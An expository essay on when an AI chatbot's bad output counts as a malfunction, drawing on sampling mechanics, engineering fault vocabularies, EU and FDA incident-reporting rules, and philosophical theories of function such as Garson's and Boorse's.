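# When an AI output is a malfunction: frequency, function and the process behind the output

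## What it means for an output to be wrong, unusual or broken

In the ordinary sense, something malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do and the cause lies in the thing itself, not in its user or surroundings. This idea is easy to apply to a kettle but harder to apply to a chatbot, which gives some wrong answers even when it is working as well as it can, and whose answers vary even when the system has not changed. Engineers, regulators and philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which bad outputs are malfunctions, based on how rare the output is, what the system is for, or what happened inside it.

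Two invented cases show the difficulty. In the first, people ask a chatbot what year some small railway station opened, and 20% of the answers are wrong. The error rate has been the same every day since the chatbot's release, and its engineers have changed nothing. In the second, one of the chatbot's servers runs with a wrong setting on one Tuesday, and 4 answers in every 10,000 have stray characters in the middle. On Wednesday the engineers restore the old setting, and the garbling stops.

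Every 10,000 answers include 2,000 wrong dates and 4 garbled replies, and the wrong dates recur every day. But only the garbling began on a particular day, with a change that somebody can undo.

### How a language model produces text

The system behind a chatbot is a large language model, which writes one text token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training has fixed. Arithmetic with the weights turns the text so far into a score $z_i$ for every text token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

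$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, is a setting rather than a learned value. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top candidates, and at zero the software takes the most probable one. Otherwise it draws at random. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the draw for its chatbot Claude covers only the most probable candidates, taken in order until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This is called top-p sampling. The software then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the cycle.

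Suppose a chatbot is asked when a station opened, the correct answer is 1874, and each year is a single text token. At a temperature of 1, the weights give 1874 a probability of 0.80, 1847 a probability of 0.18, and 1878 a probability of 0.015, with other years sharing the remaining 0.005. With a threshold of 0.99, the chatbot samples from the first three years and is wrong about 20% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the error rate to about 5%. At a temperature of zero, the chatbot always gives the most probable year, which is correct here but would always be wrong if the weights favored 1847. A 20% error rate can therefore describe two different chatbots. One gets every station right on four tries out of five. The other gets four stations in five right on every try and always gets the fifth wrong. Changing the temperature would help only the first chatbot.

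Serving software sends each request to a machine, runs the model's computation there and returns the text. Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and splits each model across tens of chips or more, so even ranking the candidate words takes coordination between chips. Because the model's words are chosen by a random draw, the same question can get two different answers when everything is working correctly. A defect can look the same from outside. With one of Anthropic's serving bugs, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

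The generating process is everything that turns an input into an output: the weights, the sampling rule, the serving software, the hardware and the surrounding instructions, such as the text a company puts before every user's message to set the chatbot's manner. The user's question is input. The instructions also reach the model as text, but they differ from the question in who controls them. This boundary matters because the cause of a malfunction has to lie within the thing that malfunctions. A bad server setting can therefore cause a malfunction of the whole generating process, but not of the weights alone.

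### Error, fault, failure and malfunction

People use "error", "fault" and "failure" more or less interchangeably, and engineering standards only partly separate them. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary *Systems and software engineering* (2017), better known as 24765, gives three senses of *error*: a human action that produces an incorrect result, a difference between a computed value and the correct one, and an erroneous state of the system. *Fault*, with "bug" as a synonym, has five senses, including an incorrect step or data definition in a program and a defect in a hardware component. A *failure* is the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, its inability to perform within limits specified beforehand, or an externally visible deviation from the specification.

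"Error" therefore refers to both the cause and the effect of a fault. A programmer's error puts a fault into the code, and when the program reaches that fault, the machine enters a state that is also called an error.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) avoids this by keeping only the internal sense. It defines a failure as an event that occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Faults can lie dormant, and many errors never reach the user. The word "adjudged" is apt because causes have causes of their own, and someone has to decide how far back to trace them.

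The garbled answers fit this chain easily. The wrong setting is the fault, and it is dormant on most requests. On a few requests, it distorts the probabilities, which is the error. The stray characters on the user's screen are the failure.

The chain is harder to fill in for the station dates. Some outputs are wrong, and if the developers had specified that at most 10% of such answers may be wrong, there would be a failure as well. But there is no obvious fault. Nobody wrote the weights line by line, so there is no incorrect step, and the training run may have gone exactly to plan. 24765 uses *defect* for a work product that does not meet its requirements, so the weights as a whole could be called defective if there were a requirement for station dates, but the developers may never have written one. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a service can also fail because the specification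 did not adequately describe the system's function, so the function is more than what the specification says. Theories of function differ on where it comes from, if not from the specification.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that error, fault and failure have no consistent meaning across standards and domains, and adopts the 24765 usage because there is no agreed one. Even within 24765, one sense of "defect" covers either a fault or a failure, so the word can mean the cause or the effect. SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, lists three definitions of failure from different bodies. The first is the loss of an ability, or an inability to stay within set limits. The second is an event in which a system or component does not perform a required function within specified limits.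 The third applies to any part of an item that does not perform to its specification, even when somebody has pushed the item past its design limits. Suppose a specification says that no answer may contain stray characters, and a server garbles 4 answers in 10,000. The server has four failures under the second definition, while the first describes a single condition, the server's inability to stay within the limit. If nobody set a limit, it is doubtful that either definition applies, because the server has not lost its ability to answer.

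24765 does not define "malfunction", although its entry for mean time to repair refers to returning "a malfunctioning system" to normal operations. Writing on AI safety can use the word broadly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides malfunctions into misalignment, roughly a system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend, and "pure malfunction", in which a system ceases to function as intended without being misaligned. Its example of a pure malfunction is the anomalous responses that the older language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave to a set of odd strings. "Ceases" fits that example badly, because the models had handled those strings poorly ever since they were trained.

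An *error* here is an output that is wrong by some standard, such as truth or the user's request, whatever its cause. *Fault* and *failure* keep the meanings that Avižienis and colleagues give them. An *unusual output* is one that is rare among the outputs it is compared with. It need not be wrong. A chatbot that answers a tax question in verse, for example, may still answer it correctly. The closest term in 24765 is *anomaly*, a condition that deviates from expectations, which may come from a design document or from someone's experience. *Malfunction* keeps its working sense from the opening paragraph until there is reason to make it more precise.

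### Four combinations

How often an output occurs is a separate question from whether the process behind it is broken. For present purposes, a process is broken if some part of it no longer runs as its builders set it up to run, and sound otherwise, though whether a process with badly trained weights counts as sound is open to dispute. Common and rare outputs can each come from a sound or a broken process, and all four combinations are familiar from ordinary machines.

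| | Process sound | Process broken |
|---|---|---|
| Common output | A phone's autocorrect changes an unfamiliar surname into an ordinary word every time | Bathroom scales with a bent spring read two kilos heavy every morning |
| Rare output | A music player on a fair shuffle plays five songs by the same singer in a row | A vending machine with a worn part drops two bars instead of one, once in some thousands of sales |

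The station dates belong in the same cell as the autocorrect, and the garbled answers belong in the same cell as the vending machine. The rule "rare means broken" gives the same result as inspecting the machine in these two cells, but a different result in the other two.

A chatbot could have the same trouble as the scales if, for months, its serving software had been cutting off the end of every long document before passing it to the model. Its summaries would always miss the last pages, and users would come to see this as normal for the chatbot. Comparing today's output with yesterday's would not reveal the fault, because both would have it.

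An AI system can produce an unusual output even when every part is working as built. Top-p sampling leaves some improbable tokens in the draw, so it occasionally selects one, such as a French word in an English sentence. How rare this is depends on whether we count tokens or answers. If the chance of an odd token is 1 in 1,000 at each step, a 500-token answer has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%, of containing at least one.

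An opposite rule of thumb, probably the more popular one, is that a machine that is often wrong must be broken and one that is rarely wrong is fine. This rule leads to the same conclusions as the inspection about the scales and the shuffle, but to different ones about the autocorrect and the vending machine, and therefore about the station dates and the garbled answers.

### What hangs on the label

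The distinction matters in practice mostly because it affects what to do next. If a part has broken, engineers can find it and restore it, sometimes within hours. If the weights yield wrong dates because of how training went, there is nothing to restore. The developers can retrain the model, change the sampling rule, or leave the system alone and warn users not to rely on it for station dates. Misdiagnosis in either direction wastes effort. New weights on a misconfigured server will garble text as the old ones did, and a search of the servers for the cause of the wrong dates could go on indefinitely. The two situations can also be hard to tell apart at first. Anthropic found the first user complaints about its serving bugs hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

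Khlaaf makes a related distinction between hardware and software failures. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, so they can estimate the time between failures and plan repairs. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause. Quoting the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, Khlaaf notes that only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar removes that cause. Khlaaf groups machine-learning models with software, where hardware-style failure rates are of little help in finding design faults. The Tuesday garbling does not fit this distinction perfectly, since a wrong setting is systematic in Khlaaf's sense but can be fixed as quickly as a blown fuse.

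Calling an output a malfunction also has legal consequences. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the obligations on such systems have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest. The draft defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Its examples include "misclassifications", without specifying an error rate. If a provider states that its recruitment filter is 95% accurate and the filter achieves this, it meets its stated performance, but each wrong decision is still a misclassification, which the draft lists as an example of a malfunction.

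When an incident or malfunction leads to serious harm, the provider normally has 15 days to report it, or 10 if somebody has died. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule can conflict with the usual first response to a serving fault, which is to undo the last change.

In the United States, whether a medical device problem counts as a malfunction can determine whether the manufacturer must report it. The Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires manufacturers to report any event in which their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, whether through malfunction, inadequate design or user error, which the rules list as separate causes. When nobody has been hurt, manufacturers must report only malfunctions that would be likely to cause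 or contribute to such harm if they happened again. A single malfunction of this kind is enough to require a report.

The FDA defines a malfunction as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim in the device's labeling, and the intended performance refers to the use for which the company labels or markets the device. A manufacturer that warns users by printing a lower accuracy figure on the label therefore also lowers the specification the device must meet, even though the device itself hasn't changed.

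## What an AI system is supposed to do

The FDA and the European Commission look for a product's purpose in its maker's documents, but a chatbot maker's documents may not mention railway stations. A system can malfunction only if it is supposed to do something, so we need another way to identify the chatbot's function before we can decide whether the wrong dates are a malfunction. Philosophers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly using hearts and tools as examples, and have recently begun to consider neural networks.

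### Where functions come from

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. According to the selected-effects theory, developed mainly by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favor traits of its type. Hearts helped our ancestors survive by circulating blood, not by making noise. A heart that has stopped still belongs to a type that selection favored for pumping, so it is failing to perform its function. Philosophers call such theories etiological because they trace functions to past causes.

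Justin Garson extended the theory to things that do not reproduce. In his version, an effect can also be a function if it explains why some members of a population persisted while others did not. A connection between brain cells can acquire a function by surviving a learning process that eliminates neighboring connections. This matters for AI because a network's weights do not reproduce either.

In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that does not depend on a part's history. An investigator picks a capacity of a whole system, and each part's function is its contribution to that capacity. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) recommends a similar approach to neural networks, taking the network apart to work out what each component contributes. These causal-role functions are convenient for engineers, who can switch a component off and see what the network can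 no longer do. But the theory gives no reason to call a component broken when it stops contributing, because the component then simply has a different causal role, or none. Christopher Boorse's theory uses what is statistically typical as the standard for failure.

With tools, it is more natural to ask what the maker intended. Intentionalist theories, as de Haas (2026) describes them in *An intentionalist understanding of software functions*, tie an object's function to the effect its designer intended it to have on its environment. *Functions From Regulation* (2004) gives the example of a loaded stapler that won't staple, which is malfunctioning because somebody designed it to staple paper. Philosophers disagree about whether software can malfunction in this sense.

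A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, bases an AI system's function on the intentions of a wider group of people. A system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, whatever it was trained for. A component gets its function from how it contributes to the system's function, and it malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution.

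The word "use" makes this definition very permissive. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent letters gives it the function of writing them, so the chatbot would fail to perform its function if it refused. Counting only the uses that the developer permits would avoid this, but it would make the developer's intentions decisive again.

### Constitution and environment

A thing can fail to perform its function without having anything wrong with it. Garson's example is an unplugged toaster, which cannot heat its coils until somebody plugs it in. The same is true of a blindfolded eye. Garson concludes that a trait is dysfunctional only if its own constitution prevents it from working in its normal environment, meaning the sort of environment in which it did what it was selected for. The working definition of malfunction also requires the cause to lie in the thing itself.

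Garson also limits a trait's function to the most immediate effect for which it was selected. Goslings imprint on the first large moving object they see after hatching, and some have imprinted on a scientist's boots. In those cases the mechanism failed if its function is to make goslings follow their mother, but it worked if its function is to make them follow the first large moving object they see. Garson prefers the second description, partly because a doctor should be able to tell from a verdict of dysfunction where to intervene. If a patient struggles to breathe because of a broken rib, for example, the doctor needs to treat the rib rather than the lungs.

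A chatbot that answers from a web page can be in the same position as the goslings. Suppose the page gives the wrong year for a station's opening and the chatbot repeats it. The chatbot has succeeded if its function is to report what is on the page, but failed if its function is to tell people when the station opened. Even then, it isn't dysfunctional by Garson's test, because it would have given the correct year if the page had been correct. So the chatbot isn't dysfunctional even without the restriction to immediate effects. The same is true of the goslings, because the first large thing to move past a nest is normally their mother.

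On a rival view, functions are selected dispositions. A disposition is what a thing would do under suitable conditions, as a dry sugar cube would dissolve in water. A trait has the function of doing something if selection favored it for its disposition to do that thing, and an instance of the trait is dysfunctional if it lacks the disposition. The unplugged toaster isn't dysfunctional on this view either, but defenders of the view argue that this is because being unplugged is temporary, and that it matters little whether the obstacle is inside or outside the toaster. A breadcrumb stuck in the ejection mechanism is inside, yet nobody would call the toaster dysfunctional if the crumb were easy to remove. It is much less clear whether a toaster that needs a 634-volt outlet is dysfunctional.

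A permanent change in the environment can therefore make a trait dysfunctional. Zebra stripes seem to have the function of deterring biting flies that carry disease. If the flies evolved so that stripes no longer deterred them, the stripes would lose the disposition for which selection favored them, even though the zebra had not changed. In this theory, a "defect" is a dysfunction with an internal cause.

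Something similar often happens to chatbots. A model learns from its training text who governs a country, and then an election replaces that leader. The weights have not changed, so by Garson's test nothing is wrong with them. On the dispositional view, the model has lost its disposition to name the current leader and is now dysfunctional in that respect. Garson's own argument about intervention fits this case awkwardly, because the remedy may well be to retrain the weights even though an election caused the problem.

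The dispositional view also allows dysfunction to come in degrees. Let $X$ be the share of relevant situations in which traits of a type did their job while selection was at work. An instance that does its job in at least that share of situations is not dysfunctional. One that does worse is partly dysfunctional, and one that never does its job is completely dysfunctional. If the station chatbot got 80% of dates right during training and still does, it has no dysfunction in this respect, even though it gets 20% wrong. In the case of the misconfigured server, if all answers were free of stray characters when the engineers tested the old setting, and 9,996 in 10,000 are now, the generating process is very slightly dysfunctional. This assumes that the engineers' testing counts as selection.

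### What training selected for

Whether training counts as selection is also disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe it as a form of artificial selection. The crucial difference from evolution, they say, is that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the model's error. Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *A framework for auditing grounding claims*, think the comparison needs more defense. Since training computes each change to the weights, it isn't obvious that there are any competing variants. Anyone who calls this selection has to explain what the variants are and how training keeps some and discards others.

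Even then, it is hard to establish why training kept a particular mechanism. Quigley and Maynard trained a small network to move around a plane in response to two-word commands, such as "red west" for a point just west of a red landmark. The network succeeded on seven of the eight commands. When they disabled the mechanism that takes in the second word, it succeeded on none. The mechanism clearly contributes to success now, but they recorded its history as "uncertified", because disabling it in the finished network does not show why training kept it. Better evidence would come from retraining the network with different rewards, or from disabling the mechanism at several points during training.

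Suppose, though, that training does select. For most language models it begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next text token across an enormous body of text. The loss on each token is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Now suppose that 70% of the passages about how long goldfish remember things give the popular answer, three seconds, which is false, and 30% correctly say months. If the model gives the popular answer a probability of $q$ and the correct one the rest, its average loss is

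$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is about 0.61. A model that gave the truth a probability of 99% would have a loss of about 3.23, and further training would push it back toward the falsehood.

It is therefore reasonable to conclude that a model with only pre-training has the function of predicting the next token, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) extends this to the whole of training, on the grounds that the later stages work in much the same way with more specialized data.

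Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that even pre-training can sometimes select for keeping track of the world. They cite Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Its internal states came to encode which pieces were where. When researchers altered those states as if a piece had changed sides, the network's predictions changed to suit the new position. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so keeping track of the situation can be an efficient way to predict text. The argument is convincing for Othello, whose rules constrain every transcript, but Coelho Mollo and Millière expect it to hold only in limited domains. It probably doesn't hold for goldfish, because to minimize its loss a model has to track what people write about them, including the part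 that is wrong.

Chatbots usually go through a further stage of training, in which people compare answers and the model is adjusted to give more of the kind they prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that this can give a model a new function, because raters reject bad answers for what the answers mean. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), a model's internal states can acquire the goal of being truthful in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a simple case in which judges rank answers purely by factual accuracy. Training then favors whatever internal states help the model answer accurately, so those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. If the model still hallucinates, stating falsehoods fluently as if they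 were facts, it is failing at something it is supposed to do.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should matter so much, since it isn't why language models are impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is a different question from which standards apply to it. That seems right, because a short final stage of training could change what counts as failure without making the model much more capable.

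But raters can reward only what they believe. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the internal states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning, the training that follows, redirects them toward human beliefs. Frogs, a favorite example in this literature, differ in this respect. A frog that snaps at a dark pellet gets no meal, so selection favored frogs for catching flies, not just for catching small dark things. In training, though, a rater who believes the goldfish story rewards the false answer just as much as a rater who knows better rewards the true one.

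The objection is strong when raters rely on memory, weaker when they look things up, and very weak when a program checks the answer, for instance by running the model's code. Raters may also prefer confident or agreeable answers, in which case training has partly selected for pleasing them. A single chatbot may therefore have the function of being right about some subjects and agreeing with people about others.

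### Parts that nobody designed

Theories that base a system's functions on its history imply, oddly, that a machine without a history cannot malfunction. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", a network that by coincidence starts out with exactly the weights of a trained chatbot and so would answer every question as the chatbot does. They accept that its internal states would have no functions at first, and that there would be no objective basis for calling its outputs correct or incorrect. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats cases of this kind as a challenge to theories that rely on evolutionary history. A company that bought the Swamp LLM and found it garbling text would probably object to being told that it could not malfunction.

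Deployment functions avoid this result, because the Swamp LLM acquires a function as soon as somebody uses it for something. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* adds that researchers who study the internals of models mostly want to predict and prevent failures at the tasks people use the models for now, and are less interested in what training once rewarded.

However, according to the same abstract, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. Nobody decided what a particular unit deep inside a language model should do, whereas the designer of a stapler knows what the spring is for.

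The abstract replies to Hurshman with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about these structures, but the abstract argues that forming them was still the minerals' function, because this was how the minerals contributed to the durability the Romans wanted. An engineer's intention for a whole network could give functions to its parts in the same way.

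This answers Hurshman well for parts that work, but parts that fail are harder to explain. The definition bases a component's function on what it contributes, so a component that contributes nothing would seem to have no function to fail at. The abstract's phrase "characteristic contribution" suggests a solution, which is to judge a component by what components of its kind normally do. With concrete, one can compare many harbor walls. But every copy of a language model has the same weights, so one would have to compare a component's behavior on one question with its behavior on others. How often it behaves in a certain way would then help determine its function.

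### The goldfish answer under each theory

Suppose a company takes a model that has only been pre-trained, adds some instructions, and deploys it to answer factual questions. A user asks how long a goldfish can remember things, and the model answers three seconds. The servers are working correctly, and this is the most common answer in the training text.

If training gave a model the function of predicting text, the model can perform that function well even when its output is false. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for researchers who study the internals of neural networks, makes this point about a model whose output states that the earth is flat. We can call the statement false, but it is a good prediction by the model's own standard. Similar reasoning supports the argument that hallucination is not a malfunction. The selected-dispositions view also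 implies this, because the model predicts text as well as it did in training.

A causal-role analysis could identify the components that produced the answer and explain how they did it. It could do the same for a correct answer, and would not show that either was a malfunction. For an intentionalist, whether the answer is a malfunction depends on whose design is in question. The laboratory that trained the model intended it to predict text, which it does. The company designed a question-answering service and chose a model unsuited to the job.

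On the deployment account, the service is supposed to answer factual questions, and it has failed. If a component's deployment function is to carry information about goldfish memory, that component has misrepresented the facts.

| Theory | What the system is supposed to do | Verdict on "three seconds" |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects, with Garson's test | Predict text like its training text | No malfunction |
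| Selected dispositions | Predict such text as reliably as it did in training | No malfunction |
| Causal role | Whatever capacity the investigator wants to explain | No verdict without a further standard |
| Designers' intentions | Predict text (the laboratory) or answer correctly (the company) | The model works; the company's service fails |
| Deployment functions | Answer factual questions | Malfunction |

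The verdicts conflict less than they appear to in the table, since some are about the model and others about the service. The process that generates the service's answers includes the weights, so the cause of the false answer lies within the service even if the weights, taken alone, are doing what training selected them to do. A drawback of the deployment account is that a company can turn a working text predictor into part of a malfunctioning service by advertising it for a new purpose, much as a manufacturer can change the standard for a medical device by changing its label.

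Further training could change the historical verdicts too. Suppose judges who checked their facts had trained the model for accuracy, but it kept giving the goldfish answer throughout that training. For this question alone, the model would be dysfunctional by Garson's test, because its own weights prevent it from answering correctly in ordinary conditions. It might not be dysfunctional on the dispositional view, because it is no less reliable about goldfish than it was during training.

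### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers provide a sharper test of whether an error comes from a system's constitution or its environment. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. A photograph might still look like a cat to people, but the network labels it a dog. The attacker changed only the picture, so the cause seems to be external. But the picture would not fool a person, so something about the network must be part of the explanation.

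In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues showed that such alterations can carry real information. They altered images so that a network would mistake each one for a member of another class, labeled it as that class, and trained a new network on the results. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person, but the new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It had evidently learned from patterns that people overlook but that help to predict what is in a photograph.

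If so, a network that responds to these patterns is doing what training selected it to do. Garson discusses a similar case involving bacteria that steer by tiny internal magnets. The magnets normally lead them away from oxygen-rich water, but a bar magnet can send them the wrong way. Garson thinks the internal magnets are still working, because they are aligning with a magnetic field as they should. An attacker's alteration would correspond to the bar magnet.

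Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argued that deep learning needs a theory that classifies artifacts and explains their causes, in the sense that lens flare is an artifact of photography. Whether a pattern is an artifact matters here because a pattern that comes from the way a network processes images is more plausibly a matter of the network's constitution than is one that exists in the world.

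Later evidence suggests that the network's own training matters more than the 2019 result implied. In 2023 Li and colleagues found that the patterns were of little use to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of an image, and concluded that the patterns were more like shortcuts specific to one way of training. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the more general possibility that networks track features useful for prediction that do not match human concepts. Such a classifier could be wrong about the cat by our standards while its internal states correctly registered something we have no word for.

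On the selected-dispositions view, a single doctored photograph would be like unplugging the toaster, a passing circumstance that leaves the network's disposition intact. If attackers became a permanent part of the network's surroundings, the network would be more like the zebra whose flies had adapted, and it would be dysfunctional even though it had not changed. On the deployment account, the network fails in both cases if people use it to identify what is in photographs.

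Developers can also change where the fault lies by what they include in training. Adversarial training, a common defense, adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. Attacks of that kind are then part of the environment in which training shaped the network, so if one still succeeds, the fault would lie in the network by Garson's test.

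## Judging malfunction by frequency

Knowing what a system is supposed to do is not enough to determine how well it has to do it. If the station chatbot's function is to give correct dates, a version that never gave one would be failing, but it is unclear whether being correct 80% of the time is good enough. The same problem arises with hearts, because they all pump blood but some pump it better than others. The best-known answer in the philosophy of medicine is to compare how well a heart pumps with how well other hearts do.

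### Boorse's biostatistical theory

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, defined disease in four steps:

1. The reference class is a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design, namely an age group of one sex of a species.
2. A normal function of a part or process is the contribution that it typically makes, within that class, to individual survival and reproduction.
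3. An organism is healthy if each internal part is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is a type of internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

Boorse uses "disease" broadly enough to cover broken bones and gunshot wounds, so this is in effect a theory of malfunction in bodies. Unlike the selected-effects theory, it bases malfunction on what a part does now in most members of the class, not on the part's history.

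Statistics are used first to identify a part's function and then to set the standard for its performance. If a squirrel escapes a car because its tail got stuck in a crack, protection from cars does not become a function of squirrels' tails, because tails hardly ever help in that way. Performance is normal if its efficiency is within or above some central range for the class, and abnormal if it is below. Efficiency means how well the part serves survival and reproduction, so a thyroid gland that produces far too much hormone is inefficient.

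Under this theory, therefore, a malfunction is performance that is both low and rare, and rarity alone is not enough. Red hair is unusual but harmless, and a long-distance runner's heart is unusual but works better than most.

Boorse's standard also applies to parts, not to overall results. Two people may be unable to lift the same heavy load, one because they have ordinary muscles and the other because they are a strong person with Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little hormone. Only the second person is ill. Similarly, counting wrong answers would not distinguish between two chatbots that each get 80% of station dates right, even if one can do no better with its weights and the other normally gets 95% right but has a broken search tool.

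### Diseases that everyone has

Suppose an epidemic made everybody blind. Eyes would no longer typically contribute to survival by seeing, so on Boorse's definition seeing would no longer be their function, and nobody's eyes would be failing. Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, traces this kind of objection to Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, whose own theories avoid the problem because they define the function of eyes by past selection. In *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, Wakefield (2014) defends a theory that avoids it in the same way. On this theory, a disorder is a failure of biological function that also harms the person. Wakefield requires harm because doctors do not regard every dysfunction as a disorder. For instance, some people have internal organs arranged in mirror image but are healthy.

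Boorse had already noticed a milder form of the difficulty. Nearly everybody has tooth decay, yet dentists treat it as a disease. Part of Boorse's answer is that people get cavities in different places, so a decayed tooth still functions worse than most people's teeth in the same position. For conditions that affect everyone in the same place, such as lung irritation from polluted air, Boorse added a clause that counts any limitation on function as a disease if environmental agents cause it. Even with this clause, Boorse's account doesn't allow for a genetic disease that everyone has.

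The point about cavities applies quite well to AI. If every chatbot gets the dates of a fifth of stations wrong, but not the same fifth, then most chatbots are right about any given station and each wrong date falls below the norm. But chatbots learn from much the same text. If they all say that a goldfish remembers things for three seconds, none of them does worse than the rest, so frequency gives no grounds for calling the error a malfunction. The environmental clause could still count it as one by treating the training text as an outside agent, but then almost every mistake a model makes would be a malfunction, because nearly everything in the weights comes from training text.

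Kraemer (2013), in *Statistical theories of functions and the problem of epidemic disease*, claims that a more detailed statistical theory can deal with both epidemic and universal disease. Under this theory, a trait keeps its function through generations that have no occasion to use it, as long as it would typically have performed the function if the occasion had arisen. A chatbot's ability to recognize the signs of a stroke could likewise keep its function even if no user had described such signs for months.

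### Where normal ends

Kraemer sets the limits of the normal range at two standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread) above and below the mean. Boorse considered any such cutoff a convention and thought its exact position rarely mattered, because most diseases fall well below any reasonable cutoff.

Schwartz thinks the position of the cutoff matters a good deal. On a bell-shaped distribution, a cutoff at two standard deviations puts about 2.3% of the class below the line, however well or ill the class is. Some serious conditions are much more common than that. Hip dysplasia affects more than 30% of some dog breeds, and senility of the Alzheimer's type affects about 16% of people over 85. The opposite problem arises in a healthy population. If every 20-year-old man's heart pumped out between 50% and 70% of its blood at each beat, all the hearts would be working adequately,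 but the weakest 2% would still count as dysfunctional.

Small chances of malfunction also add up across many functions. If a body had 100 independent functions, each with a 2.3% chance of falling below the line, only about 10% of people would be normal in every respect. This might not trouble Boorse, who accepted that everybody has some minor pathological condition at any given time, as Schramme (2021) notes in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*. It would be a problem for anyone who tested chatbots on 100 skills and rejected each one that fell below the line on any of them.

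Schwartz's remedy is to set the cutoff for dysfunction according to the consequences of low functioning. For example, two areas of the brain might both lose cells with age. If the lowest-functioning 30% of 70-year-old men for one area have symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but only the lowest 2% for the other area do, Schwartz would set the cutoff at 30% for the first and 2% for the second. The consequences must be significant losses in an activity that has long been standard for the species, so a man's heart is not dysfunctional merely because he wishes it were more impressive.

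It is hard to say what has "long been standard" for a chatbot released last spring, but manufacturers can set their own standards for their products. Schwartz gives the example of a printer model whose units leave the factory printing anywhere from 8 to 12 pages a minute. Which speeds are acceptable depends on the manufacturer's specifications, its advertising and what buyers generally understand. If a chatbot's maker set a limit on wrong dates in this way, other chatbots' error rates would show at most what limit was reasonable.

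Schramme similarly concludes that statistics about bodies are evidence of where the line between normal function and malfunction lies, but do not determine it. A part works normally if it achieves the effect that the larger system needs from it. A resting adult's heart has to pump about five liters a minute, and one that cannot is failing even if most hearts are no better. A search tool that takes four seconds is inadequate for a chatbot that stops waiting after three, even if most search tools are slower. Schramme admits that somebody still has to choose the baseline, because a heart that is adequate at rest may not be adequate for running.

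*Pathology as Reduced Efficiency* (Thorell, 2021) proposes measuring a part's efficiency by imagining it in a standard organism and dividing the organism's new life expectancy by its old one. If the standard 60-year-old has 20 years left, and would have 0.2 years with a leukemia patient's bone marrow, the marrow's efficiency is 0.01. The standard is what many members of the class could readily attain, an idea Thorell takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, so it depends partly on which impairments are avoidable. This keeps common diseases from counting as normal, but the cutoff for pathology, between 0 and 1, is still a convention.

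### Choosing the reference class

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, asks what makes one reference class right and another wrong. If heavy drinkers had their own reference class, their damaged livers would be typical of it and would therefore count as healthy on Boorse's account. This is obviously the wrong class, but Boorse cannot reject it because its members are ill, since he uses reference classes to explain what being ill is.

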